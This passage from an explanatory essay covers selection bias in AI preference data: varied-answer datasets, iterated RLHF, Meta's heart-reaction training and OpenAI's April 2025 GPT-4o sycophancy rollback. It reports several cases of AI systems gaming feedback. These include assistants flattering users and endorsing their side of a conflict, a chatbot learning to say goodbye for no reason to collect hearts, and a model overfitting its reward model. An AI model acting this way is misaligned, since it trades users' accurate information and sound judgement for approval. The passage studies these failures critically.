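The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" or a request for help with a wedding toast, and picked one of four short answers. Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote all four. The researchers had selected three that expressed different values, one at each end of a scale and one balanced between the two ends. The fourth was the model's ordinary answer.

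About 70% of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and accept social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. The researchers gave a secular-rational or self-expression answer 1 point, a balanced answer 0.5 and a traditional or survival answer 0, and averaged each person's points on each scale.

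Next, 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one and scored it in the same way. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, while people's scores fell on both sides of the middle in every country. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some leaned the other way in Hindi.

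Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap by taking the lowest score any model got on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The English answers matched 41% of human preference scores by this measure.

The other 59% did not necessarily dislike the models' answers. Participants in the United States chose the ordinary Llama answer 61% of the time. Even in India, where it was least popular, participants chose it 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The researchers left these choices out of the main scores because the ordinary answers usually leaned towards one end of the scale, which gave that end two options instead of one.

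Leaving them out also bases each person's score on very few choices. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, the average American's score on each would come from fewer than three choices. People who picked at random three times on each scale would average at least 0.5 on both about 40% of the time. If the lowest model scores were close to 0.5, chance alone could produce a figure near 41%. The evidence that models lean one way is firmer, because each model answered every prompt 20 times.

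Whether raters ever see the less common kinds of answer matters more for training. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a rater would need to read 23 answers to have a 60% chance of seeing one. Making the models' word choices more random didn't reliably help.

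Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking a model to write four at once that "represent diverse values". These sets included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival-oriented one 53% of the time. For example, given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four of its ordinary answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. In the varied set, one answer offered to talk through the task, another suggested working on it for five minutes, and a third said that life isn't all about productivity.

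### Training on answers that are too similar

The researchers then tested whether training could teach a model each of the four values. They paired prompts from PRISM with three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o acted as the rater and always chose the answer that best fitted a given value, such as the most traditional one. This removed disagreement between raters, so the researchers could focus on the effect of the candidate answers.

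The table shows results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to raters' choices without a separate reward model. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value better than the original model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Value the simulated rater preferred | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's original answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
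|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The model moved towards traditional and survival values with PRISM's answers, but it moved much further with the varied answers. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that standard training can't learn these preferences from PRISM's answers is therefore slightly too strong. Across four training methods and two model sizes, the varied answers did better than PRISM's in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was a small model that received ten examples of survival-oriented choices in its instructions instead of being retrained.

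Using 21 models therefore helped much less than asking one model for varied responses. A more representative panel of raters wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the simulated rater already had the relevant preference and applied it every time.

GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it was 86% accurate on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. Its mistakes don't undermine the main comparison, because a model that could learn from the candidate answers should still have learned GPT-4o's version of each value. But the test can't show that people with traditional values would like the results. It also covers only two scales, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge weaker evidence that varied answers would help with other kinds of disagreement.

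### A dataset built from varied answers

The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each conversation, raters first chose among three varied answers and one ordinary one, then among four varied answers on later turns. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see whether opinion on a question is nearly unanimous or evenly split, which was rarely possible with the InstructGPT data.

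The dataset still has selection bias in its raters. They needed some English to read the instructions. In India, 69% of raters were men. Raters over 55 had trouble with the software, and many needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but couldn't balance it by education.

The choice of prompts also limits what can be learned from the data. The researchers used Llama to write the preset prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects. Raters could raise those subjects in prompts of their own, but usually only one person judged the answers to each of those prompts.

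Asking a model for varied answers also can't produce an answer it would never write. In an earlier exploratory study with about 200 people per country, participants could describe the answer they wanted if none of the options suited them. This captures preferences that none of the options express, though it takes more effort than choosing from a list. Casper and colleagues recommend collecting ratings on examples that resemble real use, with extra examples of the kinds that are difficult for a reward model, but four deliberately different answers may be unlike anything the finished assistant would say.

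### How an answer could disappear over several rounds

The range of candidates could also narrow over time, as developers train successive models and ask raters to judge the latest one. In an illustrative example, one type of answer starts at 20% of a model's outputs, and 47.5% of raters prefer it while the other 52.5% prefer the alternative.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* how strongly RLHF can magnify such a narrow majority. In theory, training multiplies the odds against the less popular answer by

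(share of raters against ÷ share of raters in favour)^(1/τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty, as before. They report that developers typically set it between 0.01 and 0.1. With τ = 0.1, the multiplier is (52.5/47.5)^10, which is about 2.7, or e. The odds against the answer rise from 4 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and its share of outputs falls from 20% to 8%.

As in the earlier 70–30 example, what happens next depends on which model the developers train in the following round:

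| | Share of outputs, continuing from the latest model | Chance of appearing among four candidates | Share of outputs, restarting from the original model | Chance of appearing among four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 59% | 20% | 59% |
| After round 1 | 8% | 30% | 8% | 30% |
| After round 2 | 3% | 12% | 8% | 30% |
| After round 3 | 1% | 5% | 8% | 30% |

Without restarts, the answer has almost vanished after three rounds, even though nearly half the raters prefer it. With them, the loss doesn't compound.

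Three rounds of continued training have the same effect as a single round with a penalty one-third as strong, but the answer also becomes rarer in the data between rounds. After two rounds, developers would need almost five times as many sets of four to collect the same number that include the answer. If the first raters were unrepresentative, or tastes changed, developers would take longer to discover the mistake. Restarting reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the answer still appears in only 30% of sets if the latest model writes them.

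Losing an answer that almost everyone dislikes would be an improvement. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts to protect answers that a large minority wants. Developers could then control the variety of answers separately from how far the model moves from its starting point. At one setting, an assistant that began by giving two answers equally often would end up giving each in proportion to its support among raters. But the formulas describe the theoretical end point of training, and developers can stop before reaching it.

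### Why developers keep collecting new ratings

Despite this risk, it is useful to have raters judge successive models, because an assistant trained to earn high scores from a reward model starts to produce answers unlike those in the original ratings. The reward model wrongly scores some of these answers highly, and raters who see them can vote them down.

As with Rotterdam's investigations, this corrects scores that are too high more easily than scores that are too low. An answer that the reward model underrates becomes rarer, so raters get fewer chances to correct its score.

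*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project that tried repeated collection. Over about five weeks, the company gave its raters updated models to talk to roughly once a week and collected 22,000 comparisons. It added these to its earlier data and trained new reward models and assistants. Bai and colleagues state that they trained a new model for each round instead of continuing to train the last one, which resembles the restarting case in the table.

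Bai and colleagues tested whether the newer answers helped by training two assistants on datasets of the same size, about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only ratings of the initial model's answers, while the other drew equally on three stages of the project, including the weekly updates. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data. But the raters were Anthropic's crowdworkers, so the result doesn't show whether people with different preferences would agree. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF would make the models' answers less varied and limit what they could learn from new ratings, so they showed raters answers from several versions of the assistant at once to reduce this problem.

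*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of repeating RLHF over four rounds, using small language models and a larger reward model in place of human raters. With each round, the assistant became less able to earn high scores with answers the simulated rater didn't favor, though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Combining the ratings from every round and restarting from the original model worked best. Continuing from the latest model instead made its answers less varied, and it couldn't recover from mistakes learned in earlier rounds.

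The experiment supports restarting, since it shows that fresh comparisons can help a reward model learn a rater's preferences. But it had only one simulated rater, so it can't show what happens to answers that only a minority of people want.

Research on DPO suggests something similar. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that repeatedly collecting preferences on new answers consistently worked better than training once on a fixed dataset. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that repeated DPO can become unstable when developers keep updating the model they measure the penalty against. The newest answers may also be too alike. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) argues that a limited sample of candidates gives an incomplete picture of preferences, no matter how recent the model that wrote them.

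*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a model that millions of people use to chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, Meta collected new conversations and ratings, then restarted training from Llama 3.1. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomized tests.

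The twelfth version, the other public one, shows that fresh data can still mislead. The reward model preferred the twelfth version's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. One measure of product use fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward model and began treating win rates above 65% as a warning sign.

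Although Meta restarted from Llama 3.1 for each version, a new version could still learn some of its predecessors' habits, because the training examples included recent models' answers that the reward model had scored highly. A type of answer that had already become rare would also be rare among those examples.

Repeated selection of this kind doesn't have to eliminate minority answers. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that a model repeatedly retrained on selected examples of its own output can keep its variety if the examples are selected using several different sets of preferences. To get this protection, developers would need to keep the preferences of different groups separate instead of averaging them into one score.

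## Heart reactions in Meta AI

Developers can also learn from the buttons that ordinary users press while chatting with a finished assistant, without hiring raters or preparing sets of answers for them to compare. Meta tried this with its chatbot, Meta AI, where users can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that hired experts follow researchers' guidelines, so their ratings may not reflect what everyday users want.

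Learning from hearts reduces one kind of selection bias, because the raters are the assistant's own users. But it introduces another, because only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and users often add one to end a conversation warmly.

Meta chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were the best sign that someone would keep using the chatbot. New users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of their messages on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. These effects are small. If half of new users would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds means about 52% stay.

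### Counting silence as a negative

Meta trained its heart model, a reward model that predicts whether a message will get a heart, on a million messages. Messages with a heart were labeled 1, and all others 0. In a random sample, only about 1 in 1,000 messages would have a heart, so a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore oversampled messages with hearts until they made up 10% of the data.

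Oversampling inflates the model's predictions. A predicted chance of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9% under the odds correction used for Amsterdam's welfare model. But the correction doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, so the inflation is a minor problem for training an assistant.

The zeros are a bigger problem. If nobody gives a heart to an answer they dislike, then

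chance of a heart = chance that the user likes the answer × chance that a pleased user reacts

This formula has the same form as the one for recorded fraud. A user who closes the app after getting a correct answer to a tax question produces the same label as one who leaves in disgust. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a small deployment of an assistant for managing population health, in which users gave no rating for 307 of 354 requests. They still opened the results in 197 of those 307 cases, so the missing ratings there probably didn't mean that they had rejected the answer.

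Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, measured how much less accurate a reward model can be when it counts silence as a negative. They took three datasets in which every answer had a rating, simulated which of the good answers would get a reaction, and hid the other ratings. A reward model that counted silence as a negative explained 12%, 15% and 55% of the variation in the true ratings across the three datasets. A model that estimated the chance of liking an answer separately from the chance of reacting explained 31%, 52% and 79%.

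The difference was largest when few satisfied users reacted. But the proof behind the better method assumes that it correctly estimates both the chance that a user likes an answer and the chance that a user who likes an answer reacts to it, and the records show only the product of the two. A heart rate of 1% could mean that users like 10% of answers and react to 10% of those, or that they like 50% and react to 2% of those.

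Developers could instead ignore silence, but that leaves them much less to learn from. Kongsilp (2026, *Learning through Discernment*) simulated small shopping assistants that retrained every night on attempts their users seemed to approve of. A separate model read the users' reactions and discarded silence and vague replies. One version of this model counted polite thanks after a failure as approval, and three of the five assistants trained with it collapsed after the first night. With a stricter version, four of five assistants performed almost as well as ones trained on true outcomes, but only for two weeks. They then slowly got worse because too few reactions were clear enough to use.

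Reading users' reactions correctly doesn't help if the users are mistaken. Kongsilp also tested customer service tasks in which the simulated customer couldn't see whether the assistant had done what they asked. In these tasks, 80% of the attempts that the assistant learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

### What the hearts taught the assistant

Meta's heart model was good at predicting hearts. The researchers used it to score answers from ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in their rates of heart reactions in live tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.99, which is still strong. But this correlation doesn't show that the model could predict satisfaction among people who never react.

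Han and colleagues then trained three new versions of the assistant. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four answers, and training made it more likely to produce the highest-scoring one. The scores came from three reward models. The helpfulness model, based on paid annotators' judgments, had a weight of 0.7, and the safety model had a weight of 0.3. The heart model's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each reward model had its own set of prompts.

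Factual questions attract fewer hearts than friendly chats, but this doesn't matter much because the method compares answers to the same prompt. It matters more which of the four answers sounds most like the messages people give hearts to.

Meta assigned users to the three versions at random and collected about a million prompts for each:

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
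|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The interval calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one enthusiastic user can send many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

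Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful. If the last version's gap of 0.25 points applied to every answer, annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time. The same calculation for the middle version gives about 52%.

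Safety declined because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the heart model gave valid refusals low scores. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped. They relied on the separate safety model to counteract the problem, but safety violations still rose by more than one percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

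The most visible change was in tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The assistant also started ending conversations for no reason, with messages like "Bye! Sending Love!" In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably because satisfied users tend to react as they leave. The assistant learned to say goodbye whether or not the conversation had gone well. In one conversation with the last version, a user typed gibberish and the assistant said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

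Another round of training might correct this particular mistake, though Han and colleagues don't report a second round. If users stopped giving hearts to pointless goodbyes, each goodbye would enter the next dataset as a 0, and the new heart model could learn to score them lower. Rotterdam's records of investigations that found nothing had a similar effect.

Among the ten most common uses of Meta AI, the rate of heart reactions rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, which were also where hearts had been most common in the training data. The heart model was poor at distinguishing accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. People who want facts may have benefited little or been served worse, but their reaction rates wouldn't show much of this because they seldom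 react.

Even a sincere reaction can reward the wrong thing. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave higher ratings than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs or values, or in which they handed over personal decisions to Claude. But ratings were much lower when users had already acted on the advice or adopted its values and regretted it. A rating at the end of a conversation often comes too early to capture that regret, a weakness that also matters for OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

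### Why thumbs can't reveal how many users are satisfied

Thumbs ratings, like hearts, come only from people who choose to respond, though they seem to avoid the problem of treating silence as a negative because they record disapproval as well as approval. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found that Google's developers rated 0.6% of their exchanges with a coding assistant.

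Suppose an assistant has 1,000 conversations and 800 of them satisfy the user. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users leave a rating, the developer receives eight thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. Approval appears to be 8/28, or 29%, when it is 80%. With a million conversations and the same response rates, the estimate would be more precise but still about 29%.

The developer can't discover the error from the ratings, because very different assistants would produce the same ones:

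| Satisfied users out of 1,000 | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 8 | 20 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 4% | 8 | 20 |
| 800 | 1% | 10% | 8 | 20 |
| 950 | 0.84% | 40% | 8 | 20 |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains that the developer has two numbers, the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, but three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the response rate of satisfied users, and the response rate of dissatisfied users. Inverse-probability weighting doesn't solve this because it needs each group's response rate, and silent users don't reveal which group they belong to.

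One extra piece of information would be enough. Let κ be how many times more likely dissatisfied users are to respond than satisfied users. Then

true odds of satisfaction = (thumbs up ÷ thumbs down) × κ

In the example, the odds are 0.4 × 10, or 4 to 1, so the true rate is 80%. If the developer knew only that κ was between 5 and 15, the true rate would be between 67% and 86%.

Morandi and Viswanathan built a statistical model that starts from rough estimates of κ and of how often satisfied users respond. They tested it on 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, counting an answer as satisfactory if GPT-4 had scored it at least 7 out of 10. They then simulated which answers would get feedback, so no real users were involved. They grouped the prompts by topic and dropped about half of the answers because their prompts didn't fit any group.

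The true satisfaction rate was 62%. The simulated thumbs gave an estimate of 26%, and weighting by topic raised it to 38%. The method that used outside information gave 55%, with a plausible range from 38% to 72%. When the researchers repeated the simulation 50 times, the range included the true rate every time. Similar models without that information missed the true rate by 22 to 33 percentage points.

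The test was favourable to the method. The starting estimate for satisfied users' response rate was 7%, equal to the average in the simulation, and the estimate for κ was close to typical simulated values. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction increased the error from 2.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

Developers also need a trustworthy source for the extra information. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating κ from the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up, on the assumption that about half of all users are satisfied. With eight thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, κ is 2.5. Putting 2.5 into the formula gives a satisfaction rate of 50%, which is the original assumption. They argue that the method allows for enough uncertainty around the starting values to make this harmless, but developers still can't tell from the ratings whether 50% or 80% of users are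 satisfied.

A better source would be a random sample of conversations whose quality people have judged independently, a check that Morandi and Viswanathan recommend. If a developer asked 200 randomly chosen users whether they were satisfied, and all of them answered, a satisfaction rate of 80% would be accurate to within about six percentage points. In practice some wouldn't answer, but the developer could at least follow up with them, because it chose whom to ask.

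Developers can also examine users' follow-up messages. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the sentiment of these messages and found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of all exchanges, more than 13 times as many as users rated. About 7% of all exchanges had a negative signal and 1% a positive one. These messages are also selective, because users often have to correct a bad answer but can move on after a good one.

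### When dissatisfied users leave

A silent user may at least come back. One who leaves provides no more data at all, which can create a feedback loop. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe how it works. A model serves one group badly, so members of that group leave. The next training dataset then contains fewer of them, and the model, which aims for the best average performance, serves them even worse. The number of users in each group follows the rule

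users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

Suppose groups A and B each gain 100 new users a month, and 90% of A's users stay each month but only 80% of B's do. A settles at 1,000 users and B at 500, so B provides a third of the data. If retraining on this mixture raises A's monthly retention to 92% and lowers B's to 75%, A moves towards 1,250 users and B towards 400, and B's share of the data falls to 24%.

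New users keep B from disappearing, and the decline can level off. Whether it does depends on how much worse the model serves a group as the group shrinks, and on how readily people leave. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if both effects are strong enough, even two groups that start out equal in size and equally well served won't stay equal. In one of their simulations, two groups started with similar accuracy, but then one happened to get slightly more data. After 500 rounds, almost all the data came from that group, and the other had high error rates. In the Oakland urn model, by contrast, a chance gap between two equal areas doesn't grow on average.

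They also ran an experiment with workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers retyped tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, using autocomplete software that the researchers had trained on different mixtures of the two dialects. The researchers collected 1,000 responses on how satisfied the workers were and whether they would keep using the software, and used these to simulate how each group would grow or shrink. The workers only reported whether they would leave, and the dialect they were assigned might not have been their own.

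In the same study, the researchers tested a remedy that gives extra weight to the examples a model handles worst, without needing to know which group anyone belongs to. In the simulation based on the workers' answers, it raised the share of African-American English users who would stay from 70% to 85%, with only a slight loss for the other group. But malicious or mistaken data can look like data from a badly served minority and get extra weight too.

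Something similar could happen to an assistant trained on hearts. If people who wanted facts disliked the chattier version and left, companionship users would make up more of the remaining audience, and the next heart model would learn even more from them. Han and colleagues don't show that this happened. They found that reactions correlated with retention, but that could be because people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to give hearts and to return. Meta assigned the three versions at random, so it could have compared retention across them to test whether training on hearts drove people away, but the paper reports only users' reactions to each version.

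Evidence from other assistants is also inconclusive. Nam and colleagues found that Google developers who wrote more negative messages were slightly less likely to return, with a correlation of 0.15. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful patterns became more common in rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They suggest new models may have changed who uses Claude and who rates it, but they couldn't separate this from changes in how people behave or in the models.

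## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when they needed an accurate or critical answer. Unlike Meta's trial with hearts, which involved a test group, this update went out to ChatGPT's users generally.

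### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

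Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. The honest answer wins by 0.7 points if the thumbs signal has 10% of the total weight, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 if it has 40%. OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

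Before the release, results had generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in its A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, though some testers felt that the model was slightly off. Three employees, however, told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

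OpenAI chose to trust the A/B results. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

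The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI restored a version of ChatGPT from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results looked good.

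### Approving a model with the signal used to train it

OpenAI trained the update partly on whether users liked its answers, and approved it largely on the same basis. The A/B tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, none of which would show whether a user had been right to like an answer.

For example, suppose 100 people ask about a business plan with a serious flaw. The old version points out the flaw, and 60 people approve of the answer. The new version praises the plan, and 70 approve. If developers train on approval, the model learns to praise. If they then test it on another 100 people, they find the same ten-point gain. The second test shows that the gain extends beyond the first group, but it can't show that approval is a poor measure of good business advice.

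A live test did expose the problem with the twelfth version of Meta's character chatbot, but in that case the reward model had misjudged how users would react. OpenAI's thumbs signal may have correctly predicted how ChatGPT users would react, in which case a live test measuring their reactions would not have revealed a problem.

OpenAI needed a test that didn't depend on approval. A reviewer could have checked whether the answers mentioned the flaw, or the company could have asked users weeks later whether the advice had helped. Its offline tests covered subjects such as maths and coding, and its safety tests focused on malicious users. OpenAI overruled the tone team's judgement, which was the main check that could have caught the sycophancy.

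### Unusual raters or ordinary reactions

There are two explanations for why the ratings favoured flattery, and they call for different remedies. The users who rate responses may be unusual, in which case the ratings suffer from selection bias and a random sample of users could have given OpenAI a different result. Or most people may reward agreement in the moment. A better sample wouldn't help then, because the ratings would measure the wrong thing and would favour flattery even if every user rated responses.

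OpenAI could have told them apart by showing a random sample of users answers from the old and new versions, asking everyone in the sample to rate them, and comparing the results with the voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It has published no such data. Voluntary ratings alone aren't enough, for the same reason that they can't show how many users are satisfied.

The reported rise in daily use is some evidence that ordinary users liked the update, because it includes people who never rate responses. But a small group of heavy users could have produced much of the rise, and people can return to a chatbot without thinking its answers are good. The backlash isn't decisive either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update, but people who complain in public are as self-selected as people who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

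### How much raters prefer agreement

Experiments and older datasets give some idea of how people react when researchers ask every participant for a judgement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured more truthful answers.

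Sharma and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers to people who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One answer agreed persuasively, and the other explained the mistake. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. Because the workers didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, the experiment mostly tested whether they could recognise a convincing falsehood, not whether they enjoyed being told they were right.

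More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is modest and depends on the setting. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each answer validated the user in three public datasets. Its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of most human labellers in 92% of test cases. In the table, Anthropic's data come from the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, and Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to their own questions. The last column shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim.

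| | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Some of these choices were appropriate, because the user was often right. The last column is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, but the researchers say only that each figure in it is based on more than 100 comparisons. A figure based on so few could be off by about 15 points by chance.

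Chatbot Arena's voters may have been more easily flattered because they asked their own questions, whereas many Community Alignment raters judged answers to preset prompts. The datasets also differ in their subjects, instructions and candidate answers, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

RLHF can magnify even a modest preference like this. By the same formula as before, with τ = 0.1, a 59% preference for agreeable answers over less agreeable ones would raise the agreeable share from 50% to 97%. This assumes that no other reward signal counteracts this preference, so it matters that OpenAI weakened its main reward signal.

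Raters may also reward warmth more than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets. Preferred answers were more emotionally validating and used more indirect language, but the study found no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. However, developers sometimes use existing models to write the example answers,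 so earlier raters' tastes could enter at that stage too. The results also don't show what happens when a company adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from live users, as OpenAI did.

### People who discuss their own conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how people react when an assistant takes their side. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

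People who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than other participants did, and they were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. Across the three experiments, participants rated the flattering answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues asked every participant for a rating, so the result can't be explained by an unusual group choosing to give feedback.

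These results don't establish that most people prefer flattery. In the live chats, people rated the endorsing model's quality 0.46 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale. Judging by the study's confidence interval, individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around the average. A random person who got the endorsing model would therefore give a higher rating than a random person who got the other one about 59% of the time. Because each person used only one of the models, the data can't distinguish between most people liking endorsement slightly and a minority liking it a great deal.

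The experiments also had no neutral condition. The comparison model disapproved of the user, so part of the gap could arise because people dislike criticism rather than because they like flattery. The researchers had found that people often read "neutral" answers as mildly approving. Even so, the results support the idea that ordinary people, at least on average, reward agreement in the moment. They also show that an answer can get a better rating while making someone's judgement of a conflict worse.

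### How an average can hide a harmed minority

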